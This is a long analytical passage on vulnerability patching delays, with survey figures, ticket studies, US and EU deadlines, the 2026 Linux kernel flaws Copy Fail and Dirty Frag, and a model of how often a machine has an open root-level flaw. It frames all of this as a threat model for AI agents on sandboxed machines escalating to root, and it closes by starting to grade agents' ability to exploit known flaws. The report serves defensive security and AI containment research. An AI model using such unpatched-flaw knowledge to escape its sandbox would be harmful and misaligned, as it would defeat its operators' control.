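KEV flaws are a small fraction of what a scanner finds. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* covers all findings and reports that half were closed within 159 days across more than 500 companies. The calculation used over three billion findings, including those still open. Many findings stayed open for more than a year, and some companies closed them much faster than others.

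The five-month figure is several years old. Empirical Security took the curve from the 2019 second volume of *Prioritization to Prediction*, a series of reports on patching. Updates have become more automatic since then, and the number of new flaws per year has grown a great deal. It is unclear which change has affected the half-life more.

In Cyentia's summary of company records, firms closed half of their vulnerabilities in the first month, which is much faster for what seems to be the same measure. The two figures come from different samples of companies and different years. Companies differ so much that a different mix could shift the half-life by months.

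### Why the figures differ

| Figure | What is counted | Clock starts at | Unfixed cases included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys: median 9 days | Each KEV flaw on each machine | First detection | No |
| Qualys: 35% open at day 28 | Each KEV flaw on each machine | KEV listing | Yes |
| Verizon: median 43 days | Each KEV flaw at each company, until the last machine has the fix | First detection | No |
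| Empirical Security: half-life 159 days | Every flaw on each machine, minor ones included | First observation of the open flaw | Yes |

The figures of 9 days, 43 days and five months could all come from a single company. Suppose a scanner finds the same five flaws on each of the company's 20 servers, for a total of 100 findings. One of the flaws is in KEV, and the company patches it on 11 servers on day 9, on 8 more on day 20 and on the last one on day 43. It leaves the other four flaws, which are minor, for a general upgrade on day 159.

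The median time to patch the KEV flaw was 9 days across machines, but the company took 43 days to patch all of them because one server was late. By day 43, the company had closed only 20 of its 100 findings, and the half-life for all flaws was 159 days.

If the company never patches the last server, the flaw counts as partly patched and has no completion date, so the 43 days disappear from the statistics. The 9-day median stays the same. Neither statistic would show a problem, although an attacker on that server could use the flaw indefinitely.

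The number of machines also explains how companies can close 91% of KEV findings but fully patch only 26% of KEV flaws. Suppose each affected machine has a 91% chance of getting a fix, independently of the others. A company with 14 affected machines then has a 0.91¹⁴, or about 27%, chance of patching the flaw on all of them. With 50 machines, the chance is below 1%. In practice, fixes are not independent, because one administrator often patches many machines together, but complete patching still becomes less likely as the number of machines grows.

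The share of findings still open is more useful for assessing an agent confined to one machine, while Verizon's figure better suits a company that runs agents on hundreds of machines and wants to know whether any of them is still vulnerable. Neither figure measures the chance that a particular machine has at least one usable flaw, which depends on how many flaws affect it and whether they are concentrated on the same neglected machines. None of these datasets separates local privilege escalation from other flaws. KEV contains both kinds, and some of Qualys's 52 are local Windows kernel flaws, but the published totals combine them with flaws that an attacker can reach over the network.

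### Scans from outside

Researchers can also measure patching without a company's cooperation by scanning the internet, as Kotzias and colleagues did for servers. A scan can read the software version a server reports. For some flaws, it can also send a test message and determine from the server's response whether the server has the fix.

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, made such scans well known. Durumeric and colleagues found in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that 11% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable two days after disclosure. Almost two months later, about 3% were. The curve has the same shape as Qualys's, a steep fall followed by a long tail, but it fell much faster. Heartbleed was front-page news, and anyone on the internet could test a company's servers for it.

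Internet scans include organizations that never bought security software, which probably run the worst-maintained servers. But these scans depend on what each server reports. A server with backported fixes can look vulnerable, and some servers don't report their version.

Scans of the internet can't detect local flaws. A web server's response identifies the web server program, and perhaps the Linux distribution, but not which patches the running kernel contains. Someone has to log in to check that. A developer's laptop behind a home or office router doesn't answer such scans at all.

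The age of the software a server exposes to the internet could roughly indicate the age of its other software, if administrators who neglect one program also neglect the rest. This is least reliable for kernels, because automatic updates can keep the remote login program OpenSSH current for years on a machine that nobody restarts. Such a server may look up to date from outside while running a very old kernel.

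### How quickly attackers move

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the release of a patch, or in some studies from public disclosure, to the first known attack. It is negative if the attack came first. Qualys quotes figures from Mandiant, Google's security company, that put the mean at −7 days in 2025, down from −1 in 2024. Qualys concludes that companies can no longer beat attackers by patching faster.

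A few zero-days that attackers used in secret for months can pull the mean time from patch to attack below zero, even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers used three of ten flaws 70 days before the patch and the other seven 20 days after it, the mean is (3 × −70 + 7 × 20) / 10 = −7 days. Yet a company had almost three weeks to install the fix for seven of the ten flaws. The median, or the share of flaws attacked before the patch, would be more informative.

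The mean also covers only flaws that somebody exploited. The 2024 figure is based on 112 flaws, in a year when the industry disclosed almost 40,000. It is also based on the first attack anywhere, which for a zero-day is often a spy agency attacking a handful of targets. Most vulnerable machines are attacked much later, if ever.

Of the 52 flaws in Qualys's own set, attackers used 26 before public disclosure and 3 on the same day, so no company could have patched those 29 in time. Qualys reports that for 88% of the 52, or about 46 flaws, the average company took longer to patch than attackers took to begin. That leaves 17 flaws that companies had a chance to fix first and, on average, didn't. The average company patched the remaining 6 before attacks began. These are well-known flaws with well-documented attacks, so the odds of patching in time may be better for KEV flaws in general.

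Attacks also continue long after the first one. Verizon looked at 991 KEV flaws with detectable attacks over a year and found that nearly half were under almost constant attack, with activity on 96% of days on average. Only 20% of that group got their CVE numbers in 2024 or 2025. Companies had about two years to install a fix for the other 80%. A patch installed after the first attack therefore still prevents most later ones.

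In 2024–25, 86% of KEV findings were still open on the day CISA listed the flaw. Nappa and colleagues had found the same median share unpatched when exploits appeared. The match is partly coincidental, because a KEV listing and a first recorded exploit are different events. Still, in both periods, most machines lacked the fix when evidence of an exploit became public.

Much less is known about the timing of attacks that use local flaws. As of February 2026, KEV contained 1,526 flaws, and Verizon's data showed no activity over the past year for 535 of them. Verizon notes that these may have been attacked in ways its source could not detect. Local flaws are probably overrepresented among the 535, because an attacker who uses one is already on the machine and may send no network traffic that a sensor could record.

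## Why fixes wait: ticket records, interviews and official deadlines

A scanner record shows how long a flaw stayed open but not what staff did in the meantime. A few researchers have studied this inside organizations by reading repair tickets and meeting minutes and interviewing the people responsible. Much of their evidence concerns servers, and none of it covers developers' own computers separately.

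### Urgent patches at one large organization

*Speedrunning the Maze*, a paper from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, followed 81 security advisories through one large organization's ticket system over seven years. The advisories covered 944 CVEs, a small selection of severe flaws that regulators want fixed under strict deadlines. About 60% of the advisories needed no patch, and staff settled these in a median of 1.4 days. The others took a median of 13.2 days. Because these times come from tickets, they are probably measured from when staff took up the advisory, which can be later than the release of the fix.

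| Deadline | Where it comes from | Patched in time |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | Recommended industry practice | 16.2% |
| One week | BIO, the Dutch government's security rules | 32.4% |
| Two weeks | Typical KEV deadline | 56.8% |
| Three weeks | Typical KEV deadline | 62.2% |

The percentages fit 6, 12, 21 and 23 cases out of 37, so one case moves them by almost three points. Some advisories probably led to several tickets, since 37 is more than 40% of 81. Fourteen of the 37 cases took more than three weeks, even though these were the flaws the organization had most reason to fix quickly. The number of teams and people involved explained part of the difference between quick and slow cases.

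The researchers also found that patching under these deadlines was much faster than enterprise patching usually is. But regulators had picked these flaws for their severity, so staff might have patched them quickly without a deadline. Tickets from one organization aren't enough to separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of severity.

### Late tasks in a health service

*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) examines patching at an Australian state health agency and the American company that patched the operating systems of the agency's 1,500 servers. The study's main source was the spreadsheets in which the teams tracked their patching work from October 2016 to May 2021. Under the agency's timetable, staff were supposed to assess a patch in the first week after its release, test it in the second and install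 it by the end of the fourth. Of 232 closed tasks, 132 ran late.

The share of all patches that were late may differ from 57%, because the spreadsheets contained matters that somebody had raised for discussion, such as a failed installation, and routine patches that caused no trouble may not appear. The researchers also left out 36 tasks that were still open, which could include some of the longest delays.

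The researchers identified nine reasons for delay. Most late tasks had several, and the reasons came up 417 times in total. The researchers counted how often each reason occurred, but described the stages it affected without giving counts.

| Reason | Share of the 417 | Where it caused delay |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between teams, customers and vendors | 24.9% | Approval to install, vendor support, checks afterward |
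| Information or patches that arrived late | 16.8% | Assessment, scheduling, installation |
| Complex or faulty patches | 13.7% | Testing, installation |
| Work that tools could not do without an expert | 13.4% | Testing, installation |
| Too few staff, too little time or hardware | 9.6% | Testing of workarounds, installation |
| Management approval and change freezes | 7.4% | Scheduling of the installation |
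| Services that could not go offline | 6.0% | Installation and restarts |
| Shortcomings of the tools | 4.6% | Scanning, installation |
| Poor planning or execution | 3.6% | Installation, checks afterward |

Coordination came up about 104 times. If the researchers counted it at most once per task, it played a part in almost four out of five late tasks. Of the late tasks, 54% were at the installation stage, 15% were in testing and 15% were in the checks after installation. Tasks in assessment and testing were rarer but had longer delays, averaging 3.6 months.

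In this arrangement two organizations had to agree on almost every step, which could by itself explain why coordination came first. Dissanayake and colleagues expect approvals and staffing to matter less in some other organizations, but they think complex patches, the need for experts and trouble with restarts would cause delay in other sectors too. That seems right. *Speedrunning the Maze* also found that coordination took time. But studies like these are better at showing how a delay comes about than how common it is. An organization's own patching data may not help much either. Van Engelen (2022), in *Exploring the practice of organisational Security Patch Management from a socio-technical perspective*, tried to check interviews at one organization against its patching data and found several problems with the data's quality.

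### Machines that nobody claims

Ethembabaoglu, van Wegberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Unpatchables*, used internet scans to look for outdated software at 322 Dutch municipalities and found 154 vulnerable hosts. They then interviewed 29 professionals who worked for 54 of the municipalities. The scan results were correct for every host they discussed. In most cases, the system was unpatched because staff had not known about it. In others, staff were unable to patch it or were already phasing it out. They rarely shut a system down for security reasons.

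It was also unclear who was responsible for some hosts. A shared emergency response team warns the municipalities about vulnerable hosts. In the interview sample, the team attributed 18 hosts to municipalities whose IT departments did not consider them their responsibility. The departments considered themselves responsible for six other hosts that the team had not linked to them, so they received no warnings about those. They and the team agreed on only nine hosts. At least some of the disputed hosts seem to have been "shadow IT", systems that people set up without involving the IT department.

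The health service had a milder version of this problem. Its teams kept no shared online list of servers and their current patch versions, so they had to wait for colleagues to send the details. A virtual machine that a developer starts for a coding agent could easily be missing from every list, although no study seems to have looked at this.

### Testing, maintenance windows and restarts

A patch often depends on other software. In June 2018 the health service's contractor pointed out that some Windows servers still had Internet Explorer 7 or 8 and needed version 11. The teams had planned a week for the task, but in October they were still confirming that someone had approved the price quote, and they closed the task after 11 months. Old systems that ran critical medical services were especially slow to change. Some environments had no test system, so staff tested patches on machines in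 use, where a failure caused further delay.

Staff could install patches only during agreed maintenance windows, usually four hours long. Backups running in the same window sometimes slowed the patching, and some patches needed several restarts and didn't fit into the window. In 2019, a freeze on all changes from November 15 to December 3 pushed one team's November patches into December, and the team then skipped the December round. Even after getting approval, staff telephoned the ambulance service before patching its system, in case it was in the middle of an operation. As with the kernel fixes described earlier, a patch installed without the necessary restart had no effect.

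Fixed windows also make average delays hard to interpret, as *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026) warns. If a company patches its servers once every 30 days and needs an hour to do it, a fix released the day before the window waits one day, and a fix released just after it waits 30. The average wait is about 15 days, but hiring more staff would not shorten it. An attacker who arrives late in the cycle also finds far more missing patches than one who arrives the day after a window.

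### Official deadlines and local flaws

CISA's directive BOD 22-01 gave US federal agencies a deadline for each flaw in the KEV catalog. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. BOD 26-04, the June 2026 rules mentioned earlier, replaced it, and agencies must follow the new deadlines from December 7. To find each deadline, an agency must determine whether the flaw is in KEV, whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control.

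The deadlines in the table come from CERT/CC's guide to the directive and apply to flaws that give total control, such as a kernel flaw that leads to root access.

| Flaw and machine | Attack hard to automate | Attack automatable |
|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, machine not exposed | Next scheduled major upgrade | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, machine exposed | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, machine not exposed | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
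| In KEV, machine exposed | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Local flaws tend to fall in the slower column. A flaw counts as automatable only if attackers can automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them. CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)* lists one reason a flaw may not qualify as being that an attacker can't search for the vulnerable component over the network. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, uses a stricter rule in its *Automating SSVC*. A flaw qualifies only if an attacker can reach it over a network without an account, which excludes every local flaw.

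BOD 22-01 set no deadline for flaws outside KEV, so unlisted local flaws lose no deadline under BOD 26-04. But BOD 26-04 makes waiting the official policy for those flaws on unexposed machines. A public exploit doesn't directly change this, because exploit code now counts only as a hint that attackers could automate the attack, as Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* explains.

Under CERT/CC's guidance, an analyst should not dismiss a flaw just because it is hard to find from outside if attackers can reliably reach it through another, automatable flaw. A deployed agent doesn't need that other flaw, so by the same reasoning an agency could treat local flaws on machines with agents as automatable. That would replace an open-ended wait with a 60-day deadline.

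FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for the US government, has moved partly in that direction. It requires cloud providers to assume that an attack is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't (FedRAMP, 2026). The rule takes effect on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. CISA had published ratings for only 45.8% of CVEs when the directive came out, according to Garrity in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, so agencies will have to judge many flaws themselves.

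The usual warnings came late for one Linux kernel flaw. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) dates the flaw's CVE record to July 4, 2026, but its CVSS score of 7.8 was not added until August 17, so an administrator who ranked flaws by CVSS would have had no score for six weeks. CISA listed the flaw in KEV on August 27 with a deadline of August 30. At the start of September, its EPSS estimate was still only 1%, lower than for most scored CVEs, so an administrator who relied on EPSS would have put it near the bottom of the list even after attacks were known. Under the new deadlines, an agency that judged the flaw hard to automate could have left it unpatched on an unexposed machine for the 54 days before the KEV listing.

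European rules are less specific. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, and DORA, its regulation for the financial sector, require "appropriate and timely" action without giving a number of days. *Software Security Patch Management under EU Regulations* (Daswani, 2025) draws on 12 interviews with consultants and with staff at a manufacturer and a financial company. Interviewees said that organizations with experience of regulation patched faster once they had turned such rules into their own policies, but that the paperwork slowed newcomers at first. They also said that organizations could comply by reducing the risk in another way, without patching the flaw. The thesis does not measure patching times.

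### Deadlines compared with measured delays

In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley called the new US timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and pointed out that a three-day deadline assumes a patch or workaround exists. Measured patch times support the criticism. At the organization in *Speedrunning the Maze*, only 6 of 37 cases were finished within two days and 12 within a week. Qualys's scanner records for 2024–25 show nearly the same share, with 32% of KEV findings closed a week after the listing, though the match is partly luck because the two sources count different things. Verizon's median time to patch every affected machine was 43 days, which is even further from the target.

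The 14-day deadline looks more achievable, although the organization in *Speedrunning the Maze* still missed it in 16 of 37 cases. The paper describes the choice of deadline as a compromise, because three weeks is more realistic than 48 hours but gives attackers more time.

### The case against simply patching faster

Staff time is limited, and the number of flaws keeps growing. In *Security Stagflation*, Atkinson, the security chief at the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, cites a forecast of about 66,000 new CVEs in 2026, or 181 a day. Only about 7% of the year's disclosures are in KEV or have an EPSS estimate above 10%. Atkinson concludes that organizations should decide openly which flaws to leave for later. Each decision should have a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date, and the organization should reopen it when the flaw enters KEV or somebody publishes an exploit.

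This is sensible for most machines, but the 7% filter would have missed the kernel flaw above if its EPSS estimate was as low before the KEV listing as after it. Atkinson also recommends asking whether a flaw can be reached "from where an attacker stands". For a local flaw on a machine with an agent, the answer may be yes. On April 29, two days before CISA listed Copy Fail, the rule about published exploits would have reopened a decision to postpone patching it.

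Updates can also break working systems. The health service's staff spent long hours tracing errors to faulty patches, and hospitals once complained that their printers had stopped working after an update. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An update can even be malicious. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, and thousands of organizations installed it.

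Waiting protects against some of this. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in less than two hours, so a one-day delay would have spared customers the crash. But the SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for months, so a delay of a week or two would have made no difference. Waiting also works only if other people install the update first and report the problem. A company can get much of the benefit by updating a few machines, watching them for a day and then updating the rest.

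Caution was not the main cause of delay in the health service either. Coordination and late information made up 42% of the reasons, and a company can reduce both without testing any less. The argument for waiting is weakest for a disposable virtual machine used only to run an agent. No hospital depends on it, and if an update breaks it, the owner can restore the previous version and lose little more than the agent's unfinished work.

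## Linux kernel flaws and how long machines stay exposed

A fix for the Linux kernel passes through more steps than a fix for a browser. Kernel developers add it to the main source code, and maintainers copy it into older versions that are still supported. A distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu then packages one of those versions. The fix takes effect once the machine has installed the package and somebody has restarted it.

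Kernel flaws are also nearly all local. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) collected 6,464 CVEs that the kernel team had issued in less than two years. Of the 2,219 flaws in version 6.6 that had a CVSS score, 2,145 required local access. CVSS therefore scores almost all kernel flaws lower than it would if they could be exploited remotely.

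According to security researcher Casey Ellis, cited in InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag*, the systems most exposed to Copy Fail were container clusters that several customers share, servers that automatically test code from outsiders, and sandboxes that run AI agents' commands inside containers. He recommends giving such workloads a separate kernel.

### From the source code to a package

*An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracks patches from the main source code into long-term support (LTS) versions and then into 21 kernel branches of eight distributions, measuring delay from the day each patch entered the main source code. The study covers bug fixes of all kinds, so security fixes may move faster, and it excludes Red Hat.

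About 5% of patches took more than 100 days to reach the newest LTS versions, and 15% to 25% took that long to reach older ones. Distributions add their own delay. Arch Linux and Fedora, which move to a new kernel version every two or three months, had almost every patch within 100 days. Amazon's Linux took more than 100 days for about 20% of its patches, and SUSE's enterprise version took more than 300 days for about 20%.

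Many of the slow patches seem to have been overlooked at first. A developer can label a patch with the earlier change that caused the bug, or mark it for the LTS versions. Without a label, maintainers have to spot the patch among a few hundred changes a day. Li and colleagues found that about 30% of patches reached an LTS version after newer patches had. Half of these out-of-order patches took more than 100 days, while all the patches that arrived in order took less than 80. Only 26% to 40% of the out-of-order patches had a label, compared with 73% to 81% of the others.

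Distributions can also stop copying fixes for a while. Ubuntu 18.04 once went 144 days without taking any group of patches from the LTS kernels. Its maintainers told the researchers that Canonical had been busy with other work.

Przymus and colleagues started counting much earlier, from the change that introduced the flaw. Measured that way, the median time to a fix was 1,112 days in version 6.12 and 2,677 days in version 5.4, and they conclude that developers fix newer kernels sooner. The age of the code could explain most of this gap. Version 5.4 came out in 2019 and version 6.12 in 2024, so a flaw in 5.4 had usually existed for years longer before anyone fixed it.

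They also found practically no link between a flaw's severity and how long it went unfixed. But most of that time presumably passed before anyone knew about the flaw, when its severity couldn't have influenced developers. The result doesn't show that developers ignore severity once they have a report.

A device can receive regular kernel updates and still miss a particular fix. *Aftershock* (2026) examined this on Android phones, whose makers build each kernel from a dated branch that receives only selected fixes. In four of the eight cases where a phone eventually got a fix, the maker had switched the phone to another branch, and the old branch still lacked the fix. Few people run coding agents on phones, but a server pinned to an old kernel branch could have the same problem.

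### Restarts and live patches

Nobody seems to have published figures on how long Linux machines in general run between restarts. The best-documented case is Cloudflare, which has data centers in 330 cities. USENIX's *Embrace Fleet Reboots and Make Them Boring*, the summary of a talk by a Cloudflare engineer, describes how the company moved the servers that handle customers' traffic to monthly restarts, and mentions hosts that had gone a thousand days without a restart.

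Cloudflare now builds a new kernel about once a week, tests it and installs it over a four-week cycle of restarts, according to Arges, Zaman and Islam, in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability*. The average server therefore gets a finished kernel after about two weeks, and the last one gets it after about four. At this pace, a fix is normally running before the flaw becomes public.

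Most of Cloudflare's servers ran Linux kernel version 6.12. Four weeks after the fix for Copy Fail entered the main source code, maintainers had still not copied it to that version, so restarting the servers more often would have made no difference.

Cloudflare's staff began work within hours of the publication on April 29. Their first workaround caused a conflict in a test data center, so they withdrew it. By the evening of April 30 they had another running on all servers without restarting them. On May 4 they resumed the restart cycle with a corrected kernel, which at the normal pace would have reached the last servers around the start of June. Few companies could write their own workaround overnight. Cloudflare's monitoring also flagged a test of the exploit within minutes, although the staff who ran it were not trying to avoid detection.

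Live patching avoids the restart by replacing the faulty code while the kernel is running. CloudLinux, which sells a live patching service, released patches for Copy Fail. Red Hat made live patches for Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that became public a week later. OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists live patches for four kernel versions in a record last changed on May 20.

Each live patch has to match the kernel it modifies. The one in Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:19572* (2026) fits a single kernel version and is for customers with a special support contract. A machine on a version that the vendor has skipped still needs a restart. Live patching also makes exposure harder to measure, because the kernel normally keeps its old version number. A scanner that reads only this number would still count the patched machine as vulnerable. There seem to be no public figures on how many machines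 use live patches.

Restarting an agent's container doesn't update the kernel, because the host's kernel keeps running. A disposable virtual machine boots its own kernel each session, but the version comes from its disk image. If nobody has rebuilt that image since March, every new session runs the kernel it had in March.

### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) reported on April 30, the day after the Copy Fail write-up appeared, that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* listed one exception for the same day, Arch Linux, which was also fast in the study by Li and colleagues.

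*Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) Patches Released* (Wright, 2026) reports that AlmaLinux, a free distribution compatible with Red Hat's, released its fix on the evening of May 1. Red Hat released its own three days later. Hutchings (2026) announced the fix for Debian 11 on May 2 in *Debian alert DLA-4560-1 (kernel)*. Rocky Linux, another Red Hat-compatible distribution, followed on May 11 with *CopyFail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026). Ubuntu's *USN-8277-1* (2026), which covers version 25.10 and the newer kernels for 24.04, is dated May 19. OSV's *USN-8310-1* (2026) records that some Ubuntu kernels for Microsoft's Azure cloud got the fix on May 26.

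According to Stanescu, Ubuntu released a small update on the day of publication that protected users by switching off the affected component, though a machine already using the component might need a restart. Rocky Linux could not do the same because the component is built into its kernel.

CISA's KEV listing of Copy Fail gave federal agencies until May 15 to address the flaw, according to the vulnerability database GCVE. Ubuntu published its notice four days after that deadline, on May 19, so agencies running the kernels it covered could comply only by applying the workaround or taking the machines out of use.

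Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux kernel flaws, became public before most users had a fix. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported it privately to the kernel's maintainers on April 30, according to The Record. On May 7 he sent the details to the distributions under embargo. The same day, an unconnected person published an exploit for one of the flaws, and Kim then published his full account with the distributions' consent. At that point, Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* reported, one of the flaws had no fix even in the main kernel. InfoQ dates the end of that flaw's vulnerable period to May 10. Both flaws had CVE numbers by May 8, according to Tenable.

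AlmaLinux had a fix in production on May 8. Linuxfabrik's *Kernel Vulnerability 'Dirty Frag' (CVE-2026-43284)* (2026) reports that Rocky Linux released one the next day in an optional repository for urgent fixes. Debian's *DSA-6258-1* corrected both flaws in Debian 12. That record is undated, but the next notice in the series, which Linux Compatible reprinted, is from May 9. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051201* (2026) lists the update for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 on May 12.

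The date of Ubuntu's fix is less certain. Zaiden's notice *USN-8373-1* (2026) for version 24.04 is dated June 2 and belongs to a batch that, according to Linux Compatible, fixed Dirty Frag. Some Ubuntu kernels may have had the fix earlier.

The table gives the release date of each fix, with the number of days since publication in brackets.

| | Copy Fail | Dirty Frag |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | March 23 | April 30 |
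| Fix in the main source code | April 1 | May, the last part on May 10 |
| Publication | April 29 | May 7 |
| AlmaLinux | May 1 (2) | May 8 (1) |
| Debian | May 2 (3), version 11 | About May 9 (2), version 12 |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 | May 4 (5) | May 12 (5) |
| Rocky Linux | May 11 (12) | May 9 (2), optional source |
| Ubuntu | May 19 (20), some kernels | June 2 (26) at the latest for the batch |
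| Known attacks | KEV listing on May 1 | Limited attacks, KEV date unclear |

Copy Fail's fix was public for four weeks before the write-up, yet most distributions took at least as long after the write-up to ship it as they took with Dirty Frag. Red Hat took five days both times. The write-up's publication seems to have determined when distributions shipped the fix, and users gained very little from the four weeks in which distributions could have quietly prepared. Dirty Frag may have been slightly easier to handle because the distributions had just been through an emergency release.

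There is less evidence of attacks using Dirty Frag than of attacks using Copy Fail. SOC Prime's *CVE-2026-43500 and CVE-2026-43284* reports that Microsoft linked Dirty Frag to limited attacks by intruders who were already inside a system. UW–Madison's tracker lists it as not exploited. The difference could be due to timing or to how much evidence each organization requires.

A variant called Fragnesia soon followed the first fix and needed a fix of its own. On May 13, University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* (2026) advised administrators to keep the workaround in place even on kernels with the original fix. In a May roundup, AlmaLinux had its fixes for Copy Fail and Dirty Frag in production but was still testing the one for Fragnesia. An AlmaLinux server restarted promptly on May 1 and May 8 would soon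 need a third restart. On May 21, Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) still listed the status as ongoing. A later version of the bulletin has fixes for all affected products.

### The rest of the 2026 series

Copy Fail and Dirty Frag are the first two of nine flaws in UW–Madison's tracker, whose entries end in early July. All nine have public exploit code and a patch. The tracker marks only Copy Fail and Bad Epoll as exploited.

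Some flaws were fixed before their details were published, and others after. Debian fixed the flaws known as DirtyClone and Fragnesia on May 23 (Bonaccorso, *DSA 6295-1*, 2026). The security company JFrog published its research on DirtyClone on June 25, so Debian users who installed the update and restarted within a month were protected from it before the details came out. Those who waited until the flaw had a name and news coverage were still exposed when the research appeared.

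Ubuntu's blog, where Stanescu's post appeared, has similar posts on other flaws in the series. Their dates show roughly how soon users heard what to do.

| Flaw | Became public | Ubuntu's post | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinTheft | May 19 | May 21, workaround | 2 |
| pedit COW | June 16, with its CVE number | July 1, workaround | 15 |
| DirtyClone | June 25, with JFrog's research | July 1, fix | 6 |
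| Januscape | July 6 | July 11, workaround | 5 |

The remedies may have been available before the posts. Three of the four posts announced a workaround, which an administrator may have to undo later.

The series continued on October 20 and 21, when reports on six unfixed Linux flaws went to public mailing lists, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*. The reports came from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers. One of the six was a local privilege escalation flaw with a working exploit, but no CVE number and no fix in the main kernel. AlmaLinux had a corrected kernel in testing by October 23. As of October 24, the security company Sysdig knew of no attacks. Patch delay is counted from the release of a fix, so it would be zero for this flaw during the whole period in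 which nobody could patch it.

More such flaws are likely to be found. The company that found Copy Fail used an AI tool and says the scan took about an hour. InfoQ reports that in spring 2026 kernel maintainers were receiving five to ten valid security reports a day, many from people using AI. Faster discovery also gets old flaws fixed, such as Copy Fail, which had been in the kernel since 2017. In the short run, though, each fix that becomes public is one more that a machine lacks if it hasn't restarted recently.

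### An exposure estimate

These dates allow a rough estimate of how often a machine has at least one usable flaw. Let *r* be the number of flaws appearing per year that have public exploit code capable of letting an ordinary user of this machine become root. Let *L* be the mean time, in years, that such a flaw stays open on the machine.

The survival curve gives the probability that a flaw is still open a given number of days after it appeared. The expected number of open flaws is the sum of these probabilities over all past flaws, which equals *r* times the area under the curve. That area is the mean delay *L*, so the expected number is *rL*. If flaws appear independently and at a steady rate (a Poisson process), and the owner fixes each one separately, the chance that at least one is open on a given day is 1 − exp(−*rL*).

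This illustration assumes six flaws a year and uses three patch delays. 14 days is one of CISA's deadlines, 43 days is Verizon's median for patching every affected machine, and 150 days is close to the half-life Empirical Security gave for all findings. None of the three is a measurement of kernel patching.

| Mean delay | Expected number open | Chance of at least one | Chance if a regular restart fixes all at once |
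|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.23 | 21% | 20% |
| 43 days | 0.71 | 51% | 46% |
| 150 days | 2.47 | 92% | 80% |

The last column accounts for one kernel update closing many flaws. Ubuntu's May 19 notice, for example, covers Copy Fail and flaws in 15 parts of the kernel. The column assumes that a machine restarts into a fully corrected kernel at fixed intervals of twice the mean delay. A flaw then waits half an interval on average, so the expected number of open flaws is unchanged, but they accumulate late in the interval and the machine has more days with none. The correction hardly matters for short delays. With 300 days between restarts, it lowers the chance that at least one flaw is open on a given day from 92% to 80%.

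Using a median in place of the mean causes a larger error. At six flaws a year, Qualys's median of 9 days gives a 14% chance, while its mean of 23.6 days, which covers only closed findings, gives 32%.

The assumed rate of six flaws a year is the weakest part of the estimate. Most kernel CVEs have no public exploit, and many could at worst crash the machine, so counting them all would overstate the risk, putting the rate in the thousands and every machine at constant exposure. The nine entries in UW–Madison's tracker fall within about ten weeks, a rate of nearly 50 a year. At that rate, even with a mean patch delay of 14 days, a machine would have an 84% chance of being exposed at any given time. Those ten weeks were exceptionally busy and shouldn't be treated as typical, but with nine entries by July, six a year looks low for 2026.

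Not every flaw affects every machine, which lowers the chances in the third column. Ubuntu 26.04 never had Copy Fail, one of the two original Dirty Frag flaws did not affect Red Hat's products, and Januscape concerns machines that host virtual machines. If only a third of the six flaws applied, the rate would be two a year and those chances would fall to 7%, 21% and 56%. Workarounds lower them further. The flaws in the series also came in clusters, because researchers who had read about one went looking for others like it. Clustering means more days without an open flaw and more days with several.

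If *L* starts when a fix is released, the estimate leaves out the days when a flaw is public and no fix exists. For Copy Fail, the Ubuntu kernels fixed on May 19 got a corrected package 20 days after the flaw was published. If every flaw had taken that long to fix, an owner who restarted as soon as each fix was released would still have had an open flaw 28% of the time, not counting the workaround.

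A single mean is also misleading when machines differ a lot. If a company takes an average of 10 days to fix each flaw on nine in ten of its machines and 400 days on the rest, the mean delay is 49 days, and the formula gives a 55% chance for a typical machine. Calculated separately, the chance is 15% for each well-kept machine and more than 99% for each neglected one, which averages to 24% for a machine picked at random.

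## Tests of AI agents on known flaws

An unpatched flaw gives an agent a path to root only if the agent can exploit it. Researchers have tested AI models on known flaws in isolated environments since 2024, and the models have improved greatly. The results are easy to misread because "exploiting a known vulnerability" can mean anything from running an exploit someone else wrote to doing difficult research.

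### Four levels of ability

| Ability | What already exists | What the agent has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Running a published exploit | Working code for the flaw | Getting it to run on this machine |
| Adapting a published exploit | Code that works on another version or setup | The changes this machine requires |
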